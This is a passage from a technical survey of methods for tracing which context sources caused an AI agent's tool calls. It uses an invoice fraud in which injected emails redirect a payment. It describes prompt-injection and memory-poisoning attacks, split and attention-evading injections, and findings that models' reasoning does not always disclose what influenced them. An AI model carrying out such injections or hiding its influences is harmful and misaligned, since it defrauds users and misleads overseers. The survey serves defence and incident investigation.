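Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability that the agent makes the call at step $t$, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is what that probability would be if the observations still supplied information but could no longer steer the agent. Nobody can construct such a context exactly, so AttriGuard approximates it by rewriting the observations. The first stage turns structured data into ordinary sentences. The second turns commands into third-person reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". An optional third stage weakens claims that one action is necessary for another.

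AttriGuard then replays the decision with the rewritten observations, keeping the agent's recorded actions fixed. A proposed call passes if the replay calls the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks calls that fail.

He et al. tested AttriGuard against four standard attacks on AgentDojo, leaving out 62 of 944 cases, such as those in which the user had let the attacker's document decide the action. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time on average against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, none succeeded against either model. When there was no attack, Gemini completed 67% of its tasks with AttriGuard and 58% without it, while Llama completed 54% with it and 60% without it.

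For Llama, the replay doubled the average input from 22,770 to 45,419 tokens per task and raised the running time from 14 to 41 seconds. For Gemini, the input rose only from 11,924 to 12,804 tokens, partly because the undefended agent had spent tokens carrying out the attackers' tasks. These counts exclude the tokens used by the model that rewrites observations and judges calls.

AttriGuard's results depended on how it ran the replay. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard rewrote only structured data, but none did when it also rewrote commands. When there was no attack, requiring an exact match between calls reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.6% to 64.7%.

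AttriGuard's replay is narrower than a leave-one-out test. It can show that a source's phrasing steered the agent, but it isn't designed to detect a false claim that the agent relied on. In the copying variant, the rewritten email would still give 999 as Acme's new account. If the agent then pays 999 again, the call passes, even though it depends entirely on the email.

### From the replay to the original decision

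CausalArmor's scores measure how much the proxy depends on each source, so using them to explain a payment requires assuming that the agent depended on the same sources. Liu and colleagues found that the scores of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated strongly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model, but the models came from the same family and were answering questions from documents. Kim and colleagues use Gemma to score actions by Gemini and Claude, and they tested proxies by measuring how well CausalArmor stopped attacks. With proxies above 12 billion parameters, it stopped nearly all of them. This shows that those proxies can find injected text, but not how much the agent relied on it.

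Suppose that E and an old memory entry both give 999. Gemma might follow the email while Claude follows the memory entry, and Gemma's scores would then attribute Claude's payment to the wrong source. A proxy is more useful for choosing which sources to test on the original model, though it can still discard a source that matters. When Liu and colleagues scored sources with a proxy and kept only the top-scoring half, they retained about 90% of the important ones.

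Even if an investigator replays the decision with the original model, the altered context still differs from the original. Mahale rejects removal altogether because it puts a system in a situation unlike those it normally encounters, and instead resamples the agent's own decisions. Resampling works for a step the model generated, but an investigator has no model from which to resample an outsider's email. The investigator can instead change the email in several ways. If the agent pays 111 whether E is missing, replaced with filler or replaced with an unrelated email, the result is unlikely to come from one odd change.

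An unchanged decision is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the answer in training or another source may supply it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts leave-one-out scores to separate passages that support an answer from passages whose content the model learned in training. It adds up the positive scores and labels a passage as already known if its share of the total is below average. In the duplicate variant, this rule would label both fraudulent emails as already known, because removing either one leaves the other in the context.

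### When either source would have been enough

Suppose that, in the duplicate variant, the agent pays 999 with probability 0.95 after reading both emails, 0.94 after reading either one, and 0.001 after reading neither. Removing either email alone gives a score of $\log(0.95/0.94) = 0.01$, while removing both gives $\log(0.95/0.001) = 6.9$. CausalArmor would flag neither email. Kim and colleagues leave to future work the effects that appear only when several sources change together.

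Philosophers call this overdetermination, a familiar problem for the "but-for" test, which asks whether an event would have happened but for some earlier one. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, and discusses a forest fire for which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough. The test implies that neither caused the fire. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes the general difficulty as one of factors that are individually neither necessary nor sufficient. E1 is such a factor because E2 makes it unnecessary, and E1 leads to no payment without U and I.

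Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, propose a definition of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. They describe a situation with structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on others. For the duplicate variant, with U and I present, the account $A$ is

$$A = \begin{cases} 999 & \text{if } E_1 = 1 \text{ or } E_2 = 1,\\ 111 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

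where $E_1 = 1$ means that the agent read the first email. Their definition allows a cause to make a difference only under a contingency, a hypothetical change to something else. If E2 were absent, the payment to 999 would depend on E1, so E1 is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is E2.

The definition has to restrict these contingencies so that it doesn't count a backup cause that never took effect. In a standard example of this problem, called preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. Billy's throw didn't break the bottle, even though whether it broke would have depended on his throw if Suzy hadn't thrown.

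Halpern later modified the definition, in a form that *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts. A set of facts $X$ is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts in $X$ and the outcome all occurred.
2. Changing $X$, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the second condition.

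E1 alone fails the second condition because E2 was actually present. The two emails together satisfy all three conditions, so the pair is the cause and each email is part of it. Beckers instead defines a cause as a necessary member of a set that is sufficient for the outcome. E1 is necessary within {U, I, E1}, and E2 within {U, I, E2}. This definition resembles the minimal sufficient sets used in databases. Under all three definitions, each email is a cause or part of one.

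Preemption also affects how to design a replay. Suppose the agent read E1, stopped searching and never opened E2. If an investigator deletes E1 and lets the agent continue, it may find E2 and pay 999 anyway. If the replay keeps the recorded steps, E2 stays unread and the agent pays 111. The second replay correctly identifies E1 as the cause. It keeps E2 unread, as it actually was, and the modified definition allows holding a variable at its actual value in this way.

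These definitions don't supply the equations. Halpern and Pearl stress that a causal claim is true only relative to a model, and *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) argues that the choice of variables can change what counts as a cause. If a log stores both emails as one tool result, removing that result is enough to restore account 111. If it stores them separately, the investigator has to test removing both together.

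An investigator can't read the equations directly from a language model and has to infer them by running the model on different combinations of sources. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Twenty sources form only 190 pairs, and removing each pair in turn, with enough replays to allow for chance, would expose the two emails. If the context held a third copy of the same fraud, removing pairs would not expose the copies, because one would always remain.

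## Dividing credit among sources that overlap or combine

Removing one source at a time misses duplicates, and removing two at a time misses a fraud that appears three times. An investigator can run the model on many different subsets of the sources and combine the results into one score per source. These scores can help identify both emails in the duplicate variant, but they don't necessarily show whether either email was enough alone or both were needed.

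We write $v(S)$ for the outcome when the context contains the sources in $S$ and whatever the investigator keeps fixed. In the invoice case, the request (U) and the invoice (I) stay fixed, and $v(S)$ is 1 if the agent pays account 999 and 0 if it pays 111. For a real model, $v(S)$ would be the probability that it pays 999.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Imagine adding the sources to the context one at a time in a random order, and recording how much $v$ changes when source $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average change over all possible orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ sources,

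$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ come before $i$.

In the duplicate variant, whichever email arrives first changes the account to 999, and the other adds nothing. Each email comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. In the two-part variant, neither email has an effect without the other, so the one that arrives second gets the credit, and each value is again one half.

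Lloyd Shapley proved in the early 1950s that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that meets four conditions. Interchangeable sources get equal credit, a source that never changes the outcome gets none, the credits add up to the total change, and a source's credit for the sum of two outcomes is the sum of its credits for each. Because the total is fixed, ten copies of a fraudulent email would get only a tenth each. An attacker can lower the score of every copy by sending more of them.

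Shapley values also work when adding text undoes a result. In the earlier example, Acme's genuine warning (W) stops the payment to 999, and a forged message (F) withdraws the warning. The Shapley values are 5/6 for the fraudulent email, 1/3 for F and −1/6 for W. BLIP's search for a sufficient set left F out.

### Telling alternatives from combinations

The difference between the two variants lies in the interaction term,

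$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

It is zero when the effects of two sources simply add up, negative when the sources overlap and positive when they need each other.

| | Duplicate variant | Two-part variant |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with neither email, E1, E2, both | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Effect of removing E1; of removing E2 | 0; 0 | 1; 1 |
| Effect of adding E1 alone; E2 alone | 1; 1 | 0; 0 |
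| Shapley value of E1; of E2 | 1/2; 1/2 | 1/2; 1/2 |
| Interaction term | −1 | +1 |

The provenance polynomials contain the same information. With U and I fixed, they are $E_1 + E_2$ and $E_1 \cdot E_2$. The first counts two derivations when both emails are present, but $v$ records only whether the payment went to 999, so the double count has to come off:

$$v_{\text{duplicate}} = E_1 + E_2 - E_1E_2, \qquad v_{\text{two-part}} = E_1E_2.$$

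The interaction term is the coefficient of $E_1E_2$. The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the sources in its term, so E1 gets $1 - \tfrac12$ in the duplicate variant and $0 + \tfrac12$ in the two-part variant. Both equal $\tfrac12$, so the Shapley value no longer shows the sign of the interaction term, which distinguished the two variants.

An interaction term also depends on what else is in the context. If a third email gives account 999, the agent pays 999 with or without E1 and E2, so their interaction is zero until someone removes the third email.

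The interaction between two sources also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the probability of a payment to 999 is 0.01 with neither email, 0.1 with either one alone and 0.5 with both. The interaction is +0.31 when calculated from the probabilities but −0.69 when calculated from their natural logarithms. An investigator who reports that two sources "reinforced each other" should therefore give the scale.

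### Responsibility and credit in databases

Database researchers faced the same problem when a surprising result had more than a hundred rows in its lineage. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, adapted Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation to rank the rows. A row $t$ is a cause of a result if there is a set $\Gamma$ of other rows, called a contingency, such that the result survives the deletion of $\Gamma$ but not the further deletion of $t$. The row's responsibility is

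$$\rho_t = \frac{1}{1 + \min |\Gamma|}.$$

In the duplicate variant, deleting E2 makes E1 decisive, and vice versa, so each email has a responsibility of one half. In the two-part variant, each email is already decisive, so each has a responsibility of one. Responsibility therefore differs between the variants, while the Shapley value is the same in both.

In Meliou and colleagues' example, a user interested in Tim Burton asks a film database for the genres of films by directors with the surname Burton. The answer unexpectedly includes musicals. The film *Sweeney Todd* and three directors named Burton have the highest responsibility for that answer, one third each, so the user can see that the query was ambiguous.

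But responsibility counts only deletions. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) considers a network with three separate routes between two points, made up of one, two and three links. Every link has a responsibility of one third, because two deletions are enough to block the other two routes. The Shapley value is 35/60 for the direct link, 8/60 for each link in the two-link route and 3/60 for each link in the three-link route. Applied to injections, the Shapley value would rank an email containing a complete fraud above each piece of a fraud spread over three emails.

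Both methods require deciding which rows can receive credit and which to take as given. Suppose U and I also share the credit for the payment to 999. In the duplicate variant, the Shapley values are then 5/12 each for the request and the invoice, and 1/12 for each fraudulent email. In the two-part variant, all four sources get 1/4. The innocent request can thus score five times as high as a fraudulent email, simply because no payment happens without it.

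Computing these scores exactly can be hard even for a database. Livshits and colleagues studied yes-or-no queries that join tables without using any table twice. They proved that the Shapley value can be computed in polynomial time if the query is "hierarchical", which means that for any two of its unspecified variables, the sets of tables they appear in are nested or disjoint. For all other such queries, computing it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The query for the duplicate variant is hierarchical once the payee, amount and account are specified. The query for the two-part variant uses `Notices` twice, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but random sampling can still approximate the values.

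Meliou and colleagues found a similar division for responsibility, which can be computed in polynomial time for some queries and is NP-hard to compute for the rest. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) later showed that they had classified some NP-hard queries as polynomial, and corrected the classification.

Each value of $v(S)$ for a language model requires another run, so the choice of subsets matters much more than it does for a database, which can check a subset of rows against a known query.

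### ContextCite: a linear fit to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that needs relatively few runs:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and leave the user's query in place.
2. Draw random masks, each of which keeps every source with probability one half.
3. For each mask $m$, calculate the probability $p(m)$ that the model would produce the original output from the sources that remain.
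4. Convert this probability to its logit, $g(m) = \log\frac{p(m)}{1-p(m)}$. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, but a logit can take any value, which suits a linear formula better.
5. Fit a weight $w_j$ to each source, and use the weights as scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero:

$$\min_{w,b} \; \sum_m \bigl(g(m) - b - w \cdot m\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

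The penalty makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. If $k$ of $d$ sources matter, theory suggests that the number of masks must grow roughly with $k \log d$. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. An investigator can use the same runs to score any part of the output, such as the tool, the amount or the account, separately and without running the model again.

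Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures to evaluate the scores. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the output's log-probability when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed. For the linear datamodeling score, they added up the scores of the sources that each random mask keeps, and checked whether these sums ranked the masks in the same order as the output's actual probabilities. On two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one source at a time.

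ContextCite would find the emails in both the duplicate and two-part variants of the invoice case, but couldn't tell the variants apart. Suppose again that the probability of 999 is 0.95 with both duplicate emails, 0.94 with only one and 0.001 with neither. Without the penalty, the best linear fit gives each email a weight of 4.9. It gives the same weights in the two-part variant if the probability is 0.95 with both emails and 0.001 otherwise.

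Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a linear fit may fail when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking it on extra masks, for example with the linear datamodeling score. In the duplicate variant, that score would be perfect because the fit ranks the combinations correctly. But when one email is missing, the fit predicts a probability of about 0.60, while the true probability is 0.94. Comparing the predicted and true probabilities would expose this error.

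ContextCite also did well at finding injected text. It ranked the injection first in 90% of a set of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of a similarly small set of optimised attacks on the same model, and 90 out of 91 cases of another optimised attack on Llama-3-8B. The paper's main text gives a rate above 95%, but both Phi-3-mini results are below that. In one of the misses, the injection changed only a detail of a pool player's biography, and most of the answer still came from the genuine article. An injection that changes only an account number is similar, which is another reason to score that argument alone.

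### TracLLM: searching a long context

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the $K$ passages that contribute most to an output. With 200 passages and $K = 5$, it starts with eight groups of 25. It scores each group as a unit, keeps the best five, splits each of those in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of passages instead of in proportion to it.

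TracLLM scores a group in three ways: its effect when it is the only context, the effect of removing it, and an estimate of its Shapley value from 20 random orders. The Shapley estimate averages only the largest 20% of the observed changes, because a passage that has an effect only together with another has none in many orders. In both variants of the invoice case, this raises each email's score from one half to 1. TracLLM then doubles the removal score and takes the highest of the three.

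The first test used documents averaging about 11,000 words, with a malicious instruction inserted five times. The model was Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Removing each passage | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Shapley value, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley value, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
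| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Every method named five passages. Judging from the figures, the five insertions touched about six passages on average, so even a perfect method could not have reached a recall of 1. Removing one passage at a time failed because the other copies remained in the context. But this test doesn't justify TracLLM's running time, since giving the model each passage alone worked equally well in a hundredth of the time.

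Better evidence comes from a test that resembles the two-part variant, in which one inserted text gave Bob's favorite phrase and the other told the model to answer with that phrase. Testing each passage alone found only 14% of the malicious texts, while TracLLM found 95%. In another test, an agent for health records had 50 entries in its memory, three of them malicious. The five entries TracLLM picked included all three, and removing those five reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to zero.

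Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible text when any one of them is enough, or when all of them are necessary, provided that $K$ is large enough and the Shapley values are exact. These two cases correspond to the duplicate and two-part variants. The proof doesn't cover a mixture, such as one complete fraudulent notice and another split into two parts. If an attacker plants more than $K$ texts, the investigator can delete the first $K$, check whether the output has changed and search again. With ten planted texts, this took about two rounds on average and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

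TracLLM's component scores contain information that its final score omits. For two sources, the interaction term equals the effect of removing one of them minus the effect of adding it alone. In the duplicate variant this is $0 - 1$, and in the two-part variant it is $1 - 0$. An investigator who kept both component scores, instead of only the highest, could tell the variants apart without extra runs.

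### Long contexts and repeated evidence

The number of model calls is a more serious constraint in agent runs. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to recorded agent conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 masks. There were fewer measurements than weights to fit, so the data alone could not determine the weights. LASSO can still work if few sentences matter, but it may give weight to only one of several overlapping sentences and zero to the rest. Each use of ContextCite also took 64 passes through the model, compared with one for methods that read the model's attention, such as AttnTrace.

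*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the effect of removing each part of the context without deleting each one separately. The method slightly reduces the model's attention to parts of the context, then uses derivatives to estimate the effect of removing them completely. The number of runs depends on the desired accuracy, not the length of the context. This guarantee requires access to the model's internals and assumes that the higher-order terms in the calculation shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues checked that assumption on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Even a perfect estimate would miss duplicates, because it covers the removal of only one part at a time.

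Repeated evidence also makes it hard to tell whether the model used its context at all. Abbas and colleagues tested whether attribution scores could distinguish claims that a model took from retrieved passages from claims it recalled from training. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A low score for every passage is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from training.

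For commercial models that don't report probabilities, TracLLM compares the wording of the new output with that of the original output. This could miss a changed account number, as could MELON's comparison of whole tool calls.

### Choosing the units

The size of the units affects both TracLLM's scores and how to interpret them. Its precision and recall were 0.84 and 0.70 with 100-word passages, 0.57 and 0.99 with whole paragraphs, and 0.72 and 0.54 with sentences. Much of this variation arises because TracLLM always selects five units, while a whole injection may fit in one paragraph but cover several sentences. Removing the five units reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to between 1% and 4% at all three sizes.

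Attackers can also choose where to divide their text. Wang and colleagues tried splitting an instruction so that the wrong answer fell in the next passage, but they report the results only averaged with other settings. The test with Bob's favorite phrase is better evidence that the method can find a divided attack.

Grouping emails by sender would make E1 and E2 a single unit if they came from the same address, but an attacker can use different addresses.

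### Contexts the agent would never meet

Random deletion produces contexts very different from the one in which the agent acted. With 20 sources, only about one in 5,000 ContextCite masks removes two or fewer. When scoring a source, the Shapley value puts half its weight on contexts that contain nine or fewer of the other 19. If U and I are not fixed, three quarters of ContextCite's masks omit at least one of them, and the agent then has no reason to pay anyone. A high score may therefore reflect how the model behaves when it has little information, such as trusting an email because the invoice is missing.

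A safer approach is to use these scores to choose suspect sources, then test those sources with the rest of the context intact. The investigator first removes all the suspect sources at once. If the account returns to 111, the investigator puts them back one at a time, and then in pairs. Either email alone brings back 999 in the duplicate variant, but only the pair does in the two-part variant. This procedure also reveals a third copy if it is among the suspect sources.

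Fully comparing two suspected sources takes four contexts: with both, with each alone and with neither. If the investigator runs each context 100 times, the standard error of the interaction term is at most 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish −1 from +1 but too large to detect a slight overlap.

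## Attention, internal activity and the model's own account

Comparing two emails in four contexts, with 100 runs per context, takes 400 runs of the model. Two other kinds of evidence require fewer runs. The numbers a model computes internally while writing a tool call partly describe how it is using each piece of the context. The model may also give its own account by citing a document or writing out its reasoning. Neither kind of evidence directly shows what the agent would have done without a source, so both should be judged by how well they predict the effect of removing one.

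### What an attention weight measures

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head compares a query vector $q$ for the current token with a key vector $k_j$ for each token $j$ it can draw on. The attention weight on token $j$ is

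$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then passes on $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where the value vector $v_j$ carries the information from token $j$.

A high attention weight has little effect if the value vector contributes little. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a full stop and 0.1 on the number 999 in the outsider's email. If, at full weight, the full stop's value vector would add 0.1 to the model's score for writing 999 and the email's would add 5, their contributions are 0.06 and 0.5, so the full stop has six times the weight but about an eighth of the effect. Later layers can also cancel what a head passes on.

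Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *AttnTrace* that the attention on a passage tends to concentrate on a few tokens, often punctuation such as full stops. They suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information from the whole sentence. If so, a high attention weight on a full stop may reflect the influence of the words before it.

### AttnTrace

AttnTrace ranks the passages in a context by the attention they receive from a given output. The simplest way to do this is to average the weights over all heads, all layers and all tokens in the passage and the output. AttnTrace makes two changes. It averages only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, so a long passage with a few important words doesn't get a low score. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random subsets of the passages, each containing 40% of them. The final score of passage $t$ is

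$$a_t = \frac{1}{30} \sum_{b=1}^{30} e_b(t),$$

where $e_b(t)$ is the passage's score in subset $b$, or 0 if the subset leaves it out.

The subsets help with duplicates. Because attention weights add up to 1, sources that serve the same purpose have to share them. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the weight that any of $m$ important tokens can receive, which is $1/m$ if the tokens have identical key vectors. In the duplicate variant of the invoice case, matching tokens in the two emails could each receive at most half of a head's attention. But a random subset that includes E1 leaves out E2 about 60% of the time, and E1 then doesn't have to share attention with E2.

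AttnTrace still runs the model on altered contexts, as ContextCite does, but it keeps the recorded output fixed and reads the attention weights instead of measuring how the output's probability changes.

The table compares it with other methods, including TracLLM, Wang and colleagues' earlier search method. The injection test, already described for TracLLM, inserts an instruction five times into a long document. In the other test, an attacker planted five false documents among the 50 that a system retrieved. The model was again Llama 3.1 8B, and every method returned five passages.

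| Method | Injected instructions: precision, recall | Seconds | False documents: precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06, 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Model names its own sources | 0.22, 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Average attention | 0.77, 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94, 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94, 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
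| AttnTrace | 0.99, 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace was more accurate than TracLLM and 17 to 19 times faster. When each malicious text in an attack works alone, RAGOrigin is a faster alternative to AttnTrace. It scores every passage independently and reached 0.97 on the same false documents in half the time.

AttnTrace is more useful when an attack has several parts. When the researchers split an instruction into four segments and scattered them through the context, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.87, compared with 0.33 and 0.37 for RAGOrigin. They had to leave out the user's instruction when testing this attack, because current models otherwise tended to resist it. In a test with two texts that work only together, AttnTrace and TracLLM both found 98% of the malicious passages, but AttnTrace took 21 seconds and TracLLM 389.

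Wang and colleagues also tried AttnTrace on the health-records agent from TracLLM's tests, again with three malicious memory entries among 50. AttnTrace found 94% to 100% of the malicious entries, depending on how the attacker had written them. Its precision was at most 0.60, the highest possible when a method names five entries and only three are malicious. Removing those five reduced the attack's success rate from 76–93% to 2–7%. TracLLM had already found all three, so AttnTrace's likely advantage is speed. The malicious entries contained an optimised trigger phrase that also appeared in the user's query, which may have made them easier to find than an ordinary-looking email about a bank account.

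An attacker who knows about AttnTrace might try to write an injection that works but receives little of the model's attention. Wang and colleagues simulated this by optimising 20 tokens of an injection, for up to 10,000 steps, to produce the attacker's answer while lowering the attention on the injection. AttnTrace still ranked the injection first in every successful attack. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 50 questions and one way of optimising the text.

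AttnTrace's ranking doesn't show how the sources work together. If it worked well, it would give both emails high scores in both the duplicate and the two-part variants, so telling the variants apart would still require removing emails.

### Learning which heads to use

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) keeps the attention heads separate instead of averaging them. In one example, a model answers a question about the field goals in a football game. One head attends to the distances 27, 21 and 25, which appear in the answer, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words.

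Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient. The score of a source $s$ is

$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h} \, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, added up over its tokens and averaged over the output. To learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, AT2 removes random sets of tokens from 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and looks for the coefficients that best predict how the output's probability changes. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once for each model. Scoring a new output then takes less than half as long as running the model once.

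On question answering and summarisation, AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that make many removals for every output. It did so even for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model for which average attention worked badly. The coefficients also transferred well from general training examples to specific tasks.

AT2 transferred less well to attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it was more precise than average attention on injected instructions (0.87 against 0.77) but less precise on false documents (0.66 against 0.75). Wang and colleagues suggest that different heads matter for different tasks and that AT2 is still less accurate when several sources share the attention. AT2 also learns to imitate a linear fit to random removals, so even a perfect version would, like ContextCite, have difficulty distinguishing sources that duplicate each other from sources that act in combination.

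*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, using 1,152 attention values for each pairing of an image region with a stretch of text. The training examples include only cases where the model's final answer was correct. An investigator would need evidence that such a method also works when the model has made a mistake.

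### Gradients and attribution graphs

A gradient measures how fast the output's log-probability changes when the vector for an input token changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all tokens, and adding up their sizes within each source gives that source's score. These scores did very badly in the table above, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise, especially in long contexts. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes, so they can miss the effect of a large one, such as removing an email. If the model is almost certain to write 999, the log-probability of 999 barely responds to a small change in any source, even a source whose removal would restore account 111.

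Attribution graphs are more detailed. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes circuit tracing, the usual way to build them. Researchers train a replacement for part of each layer. The replacement expresses the layer's activity as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The graph links the tokens of the prompt to these features, and the features to possible next tokens. Each link has a weight that shows how much the item at its start contributes to the item at its end.

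In the steering variant, such a graph might show a path from the word "urgent" in the note, through a feature for urgency, to `transfer_now`. This would suggest how the note affected the decision, whereas removing the note would show only that it mattered. But the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so the investigator would still have to test the path on the original model.

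Most of these graphs also treat the attention weights as fixed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, explains that its graph shows where attention carries information but not why the model attends there, and that earlier work on language models has the same limit. In the two-part variant, E1's instruction to follow the latest notice might work by making the model attend to E2. The graph would then trace 999 to E2 and could miss E1, as a search for the copied number does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limit by explaining attention patterns in terms of the features that produce them.

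Long contexts remain difficult because an ordinary graph has separate nodes for every token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs with one set of features for each turn of a conversation. With 14 turns, four layers and up to 128 features per layer, the graph has at most 7,168 nodes. With the same number of features for each token, a 30,000-token context would need up to about 15 million. The researchers used the graphs to find which paragraph of an agent's standing instructions was relevant to a question. In every case, the relevant paragraph had a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question. This is a sensible first check, but it doesn't establish that deleting the paragraph would have changed the reply.

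Circuit tracing may also become easier to apply to new models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's ordinary neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from specially trained features, and built a tracing method that uses the neurons directly. But applying circuit tracing to real incidents is still a large step. One automated method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, was tested on a small model with short factual prompts, and its developers have low confidence that it would extend to long reasoning or adversarial prompts.

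### Citations

A citation can identify a source that supports a statement or a source that led the model to write it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first kind "corroborative attribution" and note that most work on citations deals with it. The distinction is the same as the one between support and influence in execution graphs. For example, an agent that copied account 111 from an outsider's email could correctly cite the invoice as support, but the citation would be wrong about where the agent got the number.

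Results for models that name their own sources suggest that, under attack, the text that supports an answer can differ from the text that caused it. Llama 3.1 8B named false documents with a precision of 0.68, but injected instructions with a precision of only 0.22. For Qwen2 7B, another small model, the figures were 0.92 and 0.12. Models may cite injected instructions less accurately because a false document contains a statement that appears to support the answer, while an injected instruction only specifies what to write. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and larger models may do better. In the BLIP experiments, too, the sentences a model named often failed to reproduce its answer. An attacker can also include an instruction to cite something else.

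### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is a possibly wrong or incomplete account of the decision, and it is also part of the context from which the model writes the final call. AT2 can measure how the reasoning influences that call by treating each sentence of it as a source. In tests on a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, AT2 again matched methods that require many removals.

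For an agent, the result may trace a decision only part of the way to its source, because a sentence in the reasoning can mask the email it came from, as it can in a replay. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through the model's own text to the prompt. Suppose 0.8 of the influence on the account number comes from the sentence in the reasoning and 0.1 comes directly from the email, while 0.9 of the influence on that sentence comes from the email. The email's total influence on the account number is then $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82$.

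The reasoning may not be a faithful account of what caused the decision. Researchers commonly test this by adding a hint to a question, checking whether the hint changes the answer, and then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that models do not always disclose what affected their answers. An email may therefore have caused the payment even if the agent's reasoning doesn't mention it.

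*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model's own knowledge conflicted with other information. When a model reached opposite answers to the same question, its two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as pieces that led to the same answer. Usually only the final attribution changed, except in GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed along with its answer. An agent might compare the invoice and the email in the same words each time, then choose one or the other at the end. Its reasoning would record the choice without explaining why the agent made it. However, two pieces of reasoning can score as similar even if they differ in one decisive sentence, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect.

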